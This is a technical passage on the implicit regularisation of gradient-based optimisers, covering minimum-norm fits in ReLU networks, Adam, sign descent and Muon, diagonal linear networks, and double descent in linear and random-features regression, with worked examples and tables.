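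No choice of features can reproduce this norm as a kernel norm. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, prove this with the parallelogram law, which every norm based on an inner product satisfies:

2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖² = ‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖².

The functions f = [x]₊ and g = [x − 1]₊ each have one bend of size 1, so each has norm 1. Their sum and difference each have two bends of size 1, so both have norm 2. The norm therefore violates the parallelogram law, because 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖² is 4 and ‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² is 8.

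Ongie and colleagues also extend the norm to d inputs, where it involves derivatives of order d + 1. Shrinking a function to a fraction ε of its width, at the same height, multiplies its norm by 1/ε, so functions that fit data with very narrow spikes have large norms. A pyramid-shaped function of two inputs has infinite norm for networks with one hidden layer, however wide, but a network with two hidden layers can represent it exactly with finite weights.

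### Both kinds of fit on four points

The points (−2, 2), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 2) all lie on the graph of |x|, but they don't determine a function's values between −1 and 1. The table compares four functions that pass through all the points. The parabolic fit equals (1 + x²)/2 between −1 and 1 and |x| elsewhere.

| Fit | Value at 0 | Value at 1.5 | Total change of slope | Integral of squared second derivative |
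|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural cubic spline | 0.625 | 1.453 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Straight lines between points | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | infinite |
| V shape (absolute value of x) | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | infinite |
| Parabolic fit | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |

The slope averages −1 between the two left-hand points and 1 between the two right-hand points, so the slope of every fit must change by at least 2 in total. The last three fits achieve this minimum, as does any other convex function that fits the points and has slopes between −1 and 1. Minimising the norm of all the weights therefore allows any prediction from 0 to 1 at x = 0. The cubic spline is the unique minimiser of its own criterion, but it does not minimise the norm of all the weights, because its slope runs from −1.125 to 1.125, a total change of 2.25.

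Including the biases in the norm breaks the tie. Park, Pelakh and Wojtowytsch (2023), in *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra*, describe a result by Boursier and Flammarion in which a bend at x adds √(1 + x²) times as much to the penalty as the same bend at 0. The penalty is then 2 for the V shape, about 2.30 for the parabolic fit and about 2.83 for the straight-line fit. The V shape has the smallest penalty because its only bend is at the origin. A seemingly minor choice about which parameters to include in the norm can therefore determine which of several fits to the data is selected.

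### Whether common optimisers find these solutions

Park and colleagues used the same gap to test training algorithms. They fitted a network with 200 hidden ReLUs to |x| at 30 points on either side of the gap. They compared gradient descent with and without momentum, Adam (which rescales each weight's step), and L-BFGS (which estimates curvature from past gradients). They also varied the scale of the initial weights and the strength of the weight decay.

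With small initial weights and no weight decay, the optimisers found functions close to |x|, which has the smallest possible norm. With initial weights five times the usual size, the fits were often not convex and so did not have minimum norm. Adding weight decay largely corrected this. Initial scale and weight decay mattered far more than the choice of optimiser. The effect of initial scale agrees with the theory of lazy training, since large initial weights keep a network close to its linearised version, which minimises a different norm.

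A second experiment used inputs with many dimensions. The label was 1 at the origin and 0 outside a ball of radius 1, with no data in between. When the number of dimensions is odd and at least 3, exactly one radially symmetric function has minimum norm, and its profile can be computed numerically. In 3 and 15 dimensions, the outputs of networks with 12,000 hidden units closely matched this profile when averaged over all directions.

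The match required stretching the profile by a factor of 1.05 in 3 dimensions and 2.55 in 15. Some stretching makes sense because in high dimensions the exact profile drops almost to zero well inside the ball, so a wider version fits the data nearly as well and has a smaller norm. But the researchers chose the factors by looking for a good match, so the experiment is better evidence about the profile's shape than about its width.

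In 31 dimensions, Adam learned the same profile as the other optimisers, although the sum of its squared weights was about ten times larger. Many weight vectors can represent the same function, and some are much larger than necessary. A large weight vector therefore does not prove that the learned function has a large norm.

Park and colleagues also prove that, with explicit weight decay, the functions that minimise the penalised error approach a minimum-norm fit, even in regions without data, as the network and the data set grow and the penalty shrinks slowly enough. The theorem concerns the exact minimisers, which training may not find. Their evidence for training without a penalty is entirely experimental.

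### Error bounds for labels without noise

A minimum-norm fit can also come with a guarantee on new data. E, Ma and Wu (2021), in *The Generalization Error of the Minimum-norm Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, assume that the labels are exact values of a target function f* with finite norm. They prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, the expected squared error on new data is at most a constant times

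(‖f*‖² + 1)/√n.

Halving this bound takes four times as much data. The proof has two main steps. First, a wide enough network can fit the training data with a norm only a few times that of f*, so the minimum-norm network has a norm at most this large. Second, a network with a small norm cannot fit arbitrary patterns well, so its error on new data must be close to its training error, which is zero.

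The theorem covers three models, each with its own norm. For a network with a fixed random hidden layer, it is the Euclidean norm of the output weights, and gradient descent from zero finds the minimum. For a network that also trains its hidden layer, it is the path norm, the average over hidden units of

|output weight| × (sum of absolute input weights + |bias|).

For residual networks, the norm is a version of the path norm adapted to many layers. The path norm resembles the norm of all the weights because it also multiplies the sizes of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. A finite path norm is a much weaker requirement on the target than a finite norm for any one kernel, since training can adapt the hidden units to the target. However, E and colleagues do not show that gradient descent finds the network with the smallest path norm.

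The theorem also requires a very wide network. With one trained hidden layer, the network needs at least 8n² ln(2n²)/λₙ² hidden units, where λₙ ≤ 1 is the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix on the training inputs. For 1,000 training examples, this is at least 116 million units. The theorem does not cover much smaller networks, though they may generalise just as well.

It also does not cover noisy labels, because the first step of the proof requires the target function to fit every training label. If the labels contain noise, the target does not fit them, so its norm no longer limits the norm of an exact fit, even in a network with a single input.

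## Optimisers and networks that select a different solution

The row-space proof covers gradient descent on models that are linear in their parameters. Optimisers such as Adam take steps outside the row space, and networks are not linear in their weights. Either difference can lead training to another exact fit, which sometimes minimises a different norm but can't always be described by one.

### Preconditioned gradient descent

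A preconditioner is a matrix P that multiplies the gradient before each step, usually to speed up convergence:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + ηPXᵀ(y − Xwₜ).

If training starts from zero and P is fixed and symmetric with only positive eigenvalues, every iterate has the form PXᵀc for some vector c. When the training inputs are linearly independent, the only exact fit of this form is PXᵀ(XPXᵀ)⁻¹y. *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues, 2020) shows that this fit minimises wᵀP⁻¹w among all exact fits. The Pythagorean argument still applies because P⁻¹w lies in the row space when w is this fit, so adding a null-space vector z increases wᵀP⁻¹w by zᵀP⁻¹z.

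In the example w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, let P be diagonal with entries 6 and 1. With η = 0.05, the first step goes from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0.5), and the residual halves at each step. The iterates move along a straight line to (3, 1), whereas plain gradient descent ends at (1, 2). A diagonal preconditioner has the same effect as rescaling the features, here multiplying the first by √6. If the true parameters are (3, 1), this preconditioner recovers them exactly, but the training data give no basis for choosing it.

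Mirror descent extends the minimum-norm result beyond quadratic norms. It takes a strongly convex function ψ and applies the gradient step to ∇ψ(w) instead of w, so ∇ψ(w) stays in the row space of X if it starts there. For an exact fit, this is the condition for minimising ψ(w) subject to Xw = y. In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove that if mirror descent starts at the minimum of ψ and converges to an exact fit, that fit has the smallest ψ of all exact fits, whatever the step sizes. They also show that ordinary momentum does not change the solution that gradient descent reaches from zero.

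### Adam, sign descent and Muon in regression

Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. Its preconditioner is therefore diagonal and changes during training. Sign descent, a simpler related method, moves every parameter by the same amount, each in the direction that reduces the error.

*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) proves that, with a single training example x and label y, sign descent started from zero converges to y sign(x)/‖x‖₁, where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of x's coordinates. Of all exact fits, this one has the smallest maximum absolute coordinate. In the one-equation example it is (1.67, 1.67), which predicts 1.67 at (1, 0), where the Euclidean solution predicts 1. Adam without its small stabilising constant moves along the same line, because all the gradient coordinates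 grow and shrink in proportion and Adam's division removes their relative sizes.

Even with only two training examples, sign descent can miss the solution whose largest absolute coordinate is smallest. Let the inputs be (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), with labels 9 and −4. Starting from zero with extremely small steps, the parameters first move to (1, 1, −1). There the gradient with respect to the second parameter changes sign, so that parameter turns back, and training ends at (2.5, −1, −3). This end point depends on the second parameter's early movement, and its largest absolute coordinate is 3. The solution (2.6, −1.4, −2.6) also fits both labels, but its largest absolute coordinate is only 2.6.

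Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It takes a momentum average of the gradient and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1. Among steps of a given spectral norm, meaning largest singular value, this step reduces the error fastest to first order. The example above also applies to Muon without momentum. If the three parameters sit on the diagonal of a 3 × 3 matrix and the other entries do not affect the predictions, the gradient is diagonal, and Muon replaces its entries with their signs. Training therefore ends at a solution with spectral norm 3, although one with spectral norm 2.6 exists.

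Both methods are forms of steepest descent, which takes the best step of a given size in some chosen norm. Gunasekar and colleagues found the same failure in regression with another norm, where steepest descent did not reach the solution that minimises that norm, even with infinitesimal steps. An optimiser's norm is therefore not enough to predict which least-squares solution it reaches.

Given any nonzero exact fit, Vaswani and colleagues construct a quadratic norm that the fit minimises among all exact fits. For example, (5, 0) minimises 0.2w₁² + 0.8w₁w₂ + 25.8w₂² subject to w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The norm depends on the solution, so it can describe the solution an optimiser found but can't predict it.

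### The same optimisers in classification

The results that link Adam to the largest-coordinate norm and Muon to the spectral norm mostly concern classification. With labels yᵢ of 1 and −1, a linear classifier predicts the sign of wᵀx. Its margin in a given norm is the smallest value of yᵢwᵀxᵢ over the training examples, divided by the norm of w. Maximising the margin means finding the w of smallest norm with yᵢwᵀxᵢ ≥ 1 for every example, which is a minimum-norm problem with inequalities in place of equations.

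When a linear classifier can separate the two classes, the logistic loss (two-class cross-entropy) has no finite minimiser, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction can converge. An early detour like the one in the regression example becomes negligible relative to the size of the weights. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that steepest descent does maximise the margin in its own norm, which for gradient descent is the Euclidean norm.

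*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam maximises the ℓ∞-norm margin in linear logistic regression. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends this result to several classes and shows that spectral descent, which is Muon without momentum, maximises the spectral-norm margin. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends both results to a class of nonlinear networks. Its theorem assumes that the direction of the weights converges, and guarantees only a stationary point of the margin problem, which may not be optimal.

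These results leave out Adam's stabilising constant and assume a decaying learning rate, and they depend on how fast it decays. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) analyse learning rates proportional to tᵃ, where t is training time, in models such as bias-free networks of depth L. The largest-coordinate result holds for smooth models when a is below 1/L − 1. When a is above 1/L − 1/2, they prove that no non-constant convex function of the weights can take the place of the norm, even for deep linear networks. At depth 3 these thresholds are −2/3 and −1/6, so no such function exists for a constant learning rate (a = 0).

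With slowly decaying or constant learning rates, the gradients shrink about as fast as old values fade from Adam's average of squared gradients. The relative sizes of the average's coordinates then settle, so Adam behaves like gradient descent with a fixed preconditioner. It maximises a weighted Euclidean margin whose weights depend on the path that training took, including its starting point.

Small batches can also change which solution an optimiser reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that for one family of data sets, Adam trained on one example at a time reaches the Euclidean margin solution instead of the largest-coordinate one. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) shows that for sign descent and Muon, momentum brings the mini-batch margin close to the full-batch margin. The gap shrinks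 as the batch grows or the momentum parameter approaches 1.

### What the optimiser's norm does to test error

Vaswani and colleagues tested the link between norm and error on synthetic regression data, using the neural tangent features of networks with 50 and 100 hidden units. They compared stochastic gradient descent with Adagrad, which divides each parameter's step by the root of its accumulated squared gradients. Adagrad converged quickly at many step sizes, but its test error depended strongly on the step size. Stochastic gradient descent converged more slowly but consistently generalised well.

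In regression, projecting Adagrad's exact fit onto the row space gives the minimum-norm solution, which removes this dependence. One can therefore train with a fast optimiser and project at the end. In a synthetic classification problem, projecting Adagrad's final solution raised test accuracy from 64% to 66%, although projection does not guarantee the maximum-margin solution in classification.

The researchers also proved that, for noiseless regression, no preconditioner uniformly improves on the Euclidean norm's guarantee, even when the covariance of the inputs is known. But in classification, their bounds favoured a norm adapted to that covariance, and they called the usual Euclidean margin an arbitrary standard.

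Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *From Geometry to Generalization*, prove that, for one kind of high-dimensional data, row normalisation reaches strictly higher test accuracy than either Adam or Muon. Row normalisation rescales the gradient for each class's weight vector to length 1. In the data, each class has a random mean with independent standard Gaussian coordinates, the examples scatter equally in all directions around that mean, and the number of classes grows in proportion to the dimension.

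The ranking is explained by the directions of the learned weight vectors. Under row normalisation, each class's weight vector points along the class mean, which is the best direction for such data. Adam keeps only the signs of the mean's coordinates, which turns the vector by about 37 degrees. Muon equalises the singular values of the matrix of centred class means, which also distorts the directions. All the error rates tend to zero as the dimension d grows, but Adam's is larger than row normalisation's by a factor of roughly exp(0.09d/r²), where r is the standard deviation of the test noise in each coordinate.

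The advantage over Adam can reverse when the class means and the test noise have similar covariances and vary by different amounts along the coordinate axes. Applying the same random rotation to the means and the noise restores the advantage. The rotation leaves the problem equally difficult but changes how the data line up with the axes, which Adam treats separately. Kim and colleagues also report supporting experiments on the last layer of language models, but their theorems cover only linear classifiers.

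### Diagonal linear networks

Changing the parameters can change the selected solution even when the optimiser is plain gradient descent. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, work this out for a two-layer diagonal linear network, which computes

f(x) = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, with βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

The network can represent every linear function of x and nothing else, but training updates u and v. All the weights start at the same value α > 0, so the initial function is zero.

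Each weight's gradient contains the weight itself as a factor. With very small steps, the weights therefore change exponentially: uᵢ = αexp(sᵢ) and vᵢ = αexp(−sᵢ), where the vector s is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Substituting gives βᵢ = 2α² sinh(2sᵢ), so the vector with entries arcsinh(βᵢ/(2α²)) lies in the row space. As in mirror descent, this is the condition for minimising the function with that gradient. If training reaches an exact fit, it is the one that minimises

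Q(β) = α²[q(β₁/α²) + … + q(β_d/α²)],

where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α gives the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|. As α tends to zero, the logarithm becomes nearly the same for every nonzero coordinate, and the solution approaches the one with the smallest ℓ₁ norm, the sum of absolute values. These solutions tend to be sparse, meaning most coordinates are zero. The table shows the effect of α on the solution to β₁ + 2β₂ = 5.

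| Initial weight α | β₁ (also the prediction at (1, 0)) | β₂ | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.42 | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.49 | 2.51 |

A large α makes training lazy, and the solution then also depends on the relative sizes of the initial weights. Coordinates that start with larger weights are penalised less. In the limit of small α, these relative sizes do not affect the solution.

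Which solution training selects can decide whether the network generalises. Suppose the inputs have independent Gaussian coordinates and only k of the d true coefficients are nonzero. The minimum-ℓ₁-norm solution needs on the order of k log d examples to predict well, whereas the minimum-Euclidean-norm solution needs on the order of d. At sample sizes between these, both solutions fit the training data exactly, but only the ℓ₁ solution generalises.

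Getting close to the ℓ₁ solution can require an exponentially small α, in which case training starts near a point where the gradient is zero. With three or more layers, a polynomially small α is enough. Woodworth and colleagues found in experiments that standard initialisations of deep ReLU networks lie at the edge of the lazy regime, which suggests that neither limit describes ordinary training well.

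Unlike a linear model, the diagonal network does not generally end training at the exact fit whose weights are nearest to the initial ones. Woodworth and colleagues computed that fit and found that it minimises a function that agrees with Q only in the two limits.

The loss also affects which solution training selects. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) finds that in classification, unlimited training eventually leads to the sparse solution even from a large initialisation. Diagonal networks are also a test case for grokking, in which test error falls long after training error. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments.

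### Matrix completion with every norm growing

Unlike the diagonal network, some networks do not minimise any norm, Euclidean or otherwise. Razin and Cohen (2020) prove this in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, using a 2 × 2 matrix W. Training fits three known entries, W₁₂ = 1, W₂₁ = 1 and W₂₂ = 0, and has to fill in W₁₁.

If the four entries are themselves the parameters, gradient descent from zero never changes W₁₁, so it reaches the minimum-norm solution, with W₁₁ = 0. Razin and Cohen instead write W as a product of two or more matrices and train those, which amounts to training a deep linear network. They study gradient descent with very small steps from a balanced start, where the weights of neighbouring layers have matching norms.

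Under these conditions the determinant W₁₁W₂₂ − W₁₂W₂₁ never changes sign during training. Every exact solution has determinant −1. If the determinant starts positive, W₁₁W₂₂ must stay above W₁₂W₂₁, which approaches 1 as training fits the two off-diagonal entries. Since W₂₂ approaches 0, W₁₁ must grow without limit. For example, when W₂₂ has fallen to 0.01 and the off-diagonal entries are 1, W₁₁ is above 100.

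Every norm of W therefore tends to infinity as the training error tends to zero. Meanwhile, W approaches rank 1, because one singular value grows and the other shrinks towards zero. For common random initialisations, the determinant is positive with probability one half, and scaling down the initial weights does not change its sign.

The example also works when the norms stay finite. If the observed value of W₂₂ is 0.01 instead of 0, a run that starts with a positive determinant and fits the data must end with W₁₁ at 100 or more, although setting W₁₁ to 0 would fit equally well with a far smaller norm. For any given norm, Razin and Cohen can make this gap as large as they like by choosing a small enough value of W₂₂.

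The construction rules out the claim that small initial weights always lead a matrix factorisation to the smallest solution in some fixed norm. It does not contradict the result for diagonal networks or the row-space proof, which requires a model that is linear in its trained parameters. It also does not prove that training minimises rank in general. Razin and Cohen propose low rank as a better description and support it with experiments on tensors, which are arrays with more than two dimensions.

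### A single ReLU neuron

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, go further and show that no function of the parameters, norm or otherwise, describes the implicit regularisation of a single ReLU neuron, [wᵀx]₊. Training starts at w = 0 and minimises the squared error in very small steps. With a strictly increasing activation, this would give the minimum-norm exact fit. With a ReLU, however, a training example has no effect on the update while wᵀx is negative.

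Their data set has inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with labels 16, 18 and 0, where γ ≥ 0 is adjustable. Every vector (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fits all three labels, and the shortest is (5, −1, 0). Early in training w₂ becomes positive, so for γ > 0 the third example produces a positive output and pushes w₃ below zero. Once w₂ + w₃ turns negative, the third example has no further effect, so w₃ stops changing. The final w₃ is 0 for γ = 0, about −0.04 for γ = 1 and about −0.21 for γ = 5.

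Suppose that training always selects the exact fit with the smallest value of some function R(w). The exact fits are the same vectors (5, −1, s) for every γ, but which one training selects depends on γ, so R must have the same value at all the selected vectors. Rotating and rescaling the data extends these equalities to show that R is constant everywhere except possibly at zero.

The deviation is small in practice, and for γ = 5 the selected vector is less than 0.1% longer than the shortest one. Vardi and Shamir also prove that it is never more than twice as long. The distance from w to any exact solution w* cannot increase during training, so the final w is at most ‖w*‖ away from w*, and therefore at most 2‖w*‖ away from zero. The Euclidean norm remains a useful approximate description of a single neuron, and such a bound is enough for standard guarantees on test error when a short exact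 fit exists.

For a network with one hidden ReLU and a trainable output weight, they argue that the only implicit bias that can be written as a function of the weights is towards equal norms in the two layers. Part of this argument relies on numerical experiments. They suggest looking for regularisers that are approximate or depend on the data. Gronich and Vardi later took a similar direction in their analysis of Adam, where the margin depends on the training path.

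## Exact error formulas for large random problems

When the model is linear and the training inputs are random, statisticians can calculate the excess risk of the minimum-norm solution almost exactly. Their formulas explain double descent and show when a model with more parameters than examples predicts better than every smaller one. Whether it does depends largely on how the true signal is spread over the features.

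### Features with equal variance

Hastie and colleagues let n and p grow together while the overparameterisation ratio γ = p/n stays fixed. In this limit the randomness of individual training inputs averages out, and only a few quantities still matter. In the simplest case the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let r² be the squared length of the true parameter vector β. Always predicting zero then has an excess risk of r², the null risk. The excess risk of the minimum-norm solution approaches

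σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Below γ = 1 the minimum-norm solution is ordinary least squares, which has no bias, so the whole risk is variance. Above γ = 1 the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance.

The bias grows with γ because the minimum-norm solution recovers only the part of β that lies in the row space. The row space is a randomly oriented n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional parameter space, so the projection of β onto it has, on average, a fraction n/p = 1/γ of β's squared length. The fraction lost is therefore 1 − 1/γ on average, which increases with γ.

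The variance falls because a larger model, with more columns in X, can spread each adjustment over more parameters and so fit the same noise with smaller weights. The smallest singular value of X, which adds the most to the variance, is about √p − √n, so it moves away from zero as p grows. Hastie and colleagues also show that, for γ > 1, the solution's expected squared norm tends to r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1).

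The table gives the values for r² = 5 and σ² = 1, where the null risk is 5.

| γ | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk | Squared norm of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 14.55 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 1.81 | 2.24 | 1.23 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 0.61 |

The risk grows without limit as γ approaches 1 from either side. As γ increases past 1, the risk falls to a local minimum of about 3.47 near γ = 1.81, then climbs back towards the null risk. This is double descent, but every γ below about 0.78 gives a lower risk than that local minimum. If r² is no larger than σ², the risk above γ = 1 never falls below the null risk.

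As γ grows, the norm keeps falling after the risk has started to rise, so a small norm does not guarantee a small error. At γ = 10 the solution is short mainly because it has lost nine tenths of the squared length of β, and its predictions are little better than always predicting zero.

The curve also doesn't describe what happens when an analyst adds features to a fixed problem. In this model all p features matter and r² stays the same, so increasing p changes the true model by spreading the same total signal over more features.

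According to *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), Vallet and colleagues observed the peak in 1989, in experiments with minimum-norm regression that varied the amount of training data.

### Features missing from the model

Larger models look better when smaller ones leave out relevant features. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2020) studies a model that uses p of D independent Gaussian features. An unused feature acts like extra label noise, so adding it to the model increases the signal and reduces the noise.

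Their formula is exact for any finite n and p. If β_in and β_out are the true parameters of the used and unused features, the test error for p ≥ n + 2 is

‖β_in‖²(1 − n/p) + (‖β_out‖² + σ²)(1 + n/(p − n − 1)).

Suppose there are 40 training examples and 100 features, with ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, and the model uses a random subset of the features. The expected test error is 1.04 with no features and 1.72 with 20, and it is infinite with 39, 40 or 41. It then falls to 1.57 with 60 features and 0.67 with all 100, which is the lowest error for any number of features.

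This result requires the features to be selected at random. Belkin and colleagues also consider an analyst who knows which features matter most and adds them in that order. If the squared parameter of the jth feature is proportional to 1/j², their formula gives a minimum test error of about 0.12 with 14 features, compared with 0.67 with all 100. The largest model is best only when many features each matter a little and the analyst doesn't know which to keep.

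Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, derive similar formulas for noisy labels and features that are waves of different frequencies. They find that low noise favours the large model and that high noise can favour a small one. According to their formulas, the model with all D features beats every model with p < n when the total noise is less than the total signal. If the noise exceeds the signal, no model of any size beats predicting zero.

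The gain from extra features can also be small. Hastie and colleagues analyse a model in which the unobserved share of the signal shrinks as γ grows. In an example that again has r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the unobserved share is 1/(1 + γ) and the risk is measured relative to a predictor that sees every feature. For every γ between 0 and 1, the risk is above 5, the null risk from always predicting zero. It falls to a minimum of about 4.62 near γ = 5.4, where the model has more than five times as many parameters as examples, then rises back towards 5.

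### A signal in the high-variance directions

So far every feature has had the same variance. Real features are usually correlated, so that the inputs vary a lot in some directions and little in others. Let τ₁, …, τₚ be the variances along the principal directions of the inputs. Montanari (2025), in *Overparametrized models*, presents a general formula that he proved with Chen Cheng. It rests on an effective penalty λ⋆, the solution of

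τ₁/(τ₁ + λ⋆) + … + τₚ/(τₚ + λ⋆) = n.

On average, the minimum-norm solution keeps a fraction τᵢ/(τᵢ + λ⋆) of the signal along direction i. It therefore behaves like ridge regression with a positive penalty, although its actual penalty is zero. When all the variances are 1, λ⋆ equals γ − 1 and the fraction is 1/γ in every direction, as before. When the variances differ, the solution keeps most of the signal along high-variance directions and little along low-variance ones, so the risk depends on which directions contain β.

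Hastie and colleagues analyse a favourable case, the latent-space model. The labels depend on d hidden variables, and each of the p observed features is a weighted sum of these variables plus independent noise. The hidden variables produce d directions of high variance, and β lies in the span of these directions. The other p − d directions contain only noise.

The table applies their formulas to one of the settings they simulate, with 400 examples, 20 hidden variables and no noise in the labels. Each feature contains equal amounts of signal and noise, and always predicting zero would give a test error of 1.

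| Features | γ | Fraction kept, high-variance directions | Fraction kept, other directions | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 440 | 1.1 | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 800 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.051 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| 40,000 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

The test error never falls much below 0.18 in models with fewer features than examples. Beyond the peak, the error falls steadily and is lowest when γ is very large. Each new feature is another noisy measurement of the same 20 hidden variables, so adding features averages out the measurement noise. The minimum-norm solution also spreads the fit over so many noise directions that each contributes almost nothing to a new prediction.

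The same algorithm at the same γ can therefore be nearly useless or nearly perfect, depending entirely on the data. At γ = 10, the equal-variance model's risk is 92% of the null risk, while the latent-space model's test error is under 1% of the error from predicting zero.

### How extra data can raise the error

The formulas also describe a fixed model that receives more and more data. As n grows towards p, γ falls towards 1, and the risk climbs the far side of the peak. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, illustrates this with 1,000 equal-variance features, ‖β‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1. For n below p the excess risk is about

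(1 − n/p)‖β‖² + σ²n/(p − n).

This gives a risk of 0.51 with 500 examples, 0.19 with 900, and 0.51 again with 980. The risk diverges at 1,000 examples and doesn't return to 0.19 until there are about 1,053.

To see how a single example does harm, let ŵ fit the first n examples exactly, and let e be its error on the next one. The new input splits into a part in the span of the earlier inputs and a part u perpendicular to them. Only a move along u can correct the error without disturbing the earlier fits, so the new minimum-norm solution is

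ŵ + (e/‖u‖²)u.

The solution moves by |e|/‖u‖. The squared length of u is about p − n on average, because that many directions are still free. With p = 1,000 and n = 500, correcting an error of 1 moves the solution by about 0.04. With n = 999, only one free direction remains, and the same correction moves the solution by about 1, which is the length of β. If e is mostly label noise, this move takes the solution away from β. The next example then tends to have a larger error, which requires another large correction.

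The new input also reduces the bias by enlarging the row space, but near the peak the variance rises by more than the bias falls. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives the distribution of the risk around its limiting value, so confidence intervals can be used to confirm that adding data increases the risk at finite sample sizes. An optimally tuned ridge penalty removes the peak in these models.

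### The smallest nonzero singular value

The peak comes from the smallest nonzero singular value of X. Nakkiran points out that a new input near the threshold increases the rank of X but lies mostly in the span of the earlier inputs. X therefore gains a very small singular value, which magnifies the label noise.

A small singular value also slows training. In *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues (2021) study gradient descent stopped after T steps, whereas most earlier work analysed the exact minimum-norm solution. They track λ̂, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, which equals the squared smallest nonzero singular value of X, divided by n. For equal-variance features, λ̂ is close to (√γ − 1)², so it falls to zero at γ = 1 and rises on both sides.

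For labels without noise, they prove that gradient descent with step size α, started from zero, has an excess risk of at most

(1 − αλ̂)²ᵀ‖β‖² + a term of order ‖β‖²/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

The first term measures how much training has yet to fit in the direction it learns most slowly. With α = 0.05, halving the distance to the solution in that direction takes about 3 steps at γ = 10, 81 steps at γ = 2 and 5,800 steps at γ = 1.1. The bound therefore peaks at γ = 1 for any fixed number of steps. Noisy labels add terms that grow as λ̂ shrinks, including 4σ²/(nλ̂²).

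Kuzborskij and colleagues conclude that optimisation alone causes double descent when the labels have no noise, and their noise-free simulations with 20 examples also show a peak. But this conclusion does not hold for every linear problem. If the features are Gaussian with equal variance and the model includes all of them, the expected risk after T steps from zero is ‖β‖² times the average of (1 − αλ)²ᵀ over all p eigenvalues λ of XᵀX/n. This average rises steadily with γ and has no peak, because only a small share of the directions are slow near γ = 1. The bound treats all of β as if it lay in the slowest direction.

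The bound is also loose. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, its second term alone is more than twice ‖β‖², so it allows a larger error than predicting zero would give. It is more useful for identifying where training is slow than for estimating the size of the error.

The researchers then looked for the same dip in neural networks by training networks with one hidden layer on 1,000 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and from FashionMNIST (clothing), using the squared error. The test error had a small peak at around 1,000 hidden units. At the same width, the smallest eigenvalue of the hidden layer's features dipped sharply, both at initialisation and throughout training, even as the hidden weights changed. On MNIST, networks with three hidden layers had a deeper dip and a larger rise in test error. The dip and the rise occur together, as the linear analysis predicts, but the researchers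 only conjecture that they are linked in networks.

### Random nonlinear features

A network whose hidden weights stay at their random initial values is a linear model with nonlinear features. The linear formulas can remain accurate for such a model even though the features of one input are far from independent, all being functions of the same few numbers. Hastie and colleagues prove that the equal-variance formula still holds when the activation function has no linear component, as with a suitably shifted and scaled absolute value. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian and that the parameters β point in a random direction in feature space. The number of inputs does not affect the limit.

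Most activation functions have a linear component, so each feature is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a nonlinear remainder that behaves like independent noise. The latent-space model has the same structure, with the network's inputs as the hidden variables. This suggests that wider networks should predict better.

Mei and Montanari (2019) confirm this with a full formula in *The generalization error of random features regression*. The numbers of inputs, hidden units and examples all grow in proportion, so the size of the model can vary while the target function stays fixed. Beyond p = n, the error without a penalty falls steadily as the network widens. For any fixed penalty, the lowest error also comes at extreme width. Unlike the result for the missing-feature model, this one doesn't depend on the assumption that small models leave out part of the data.

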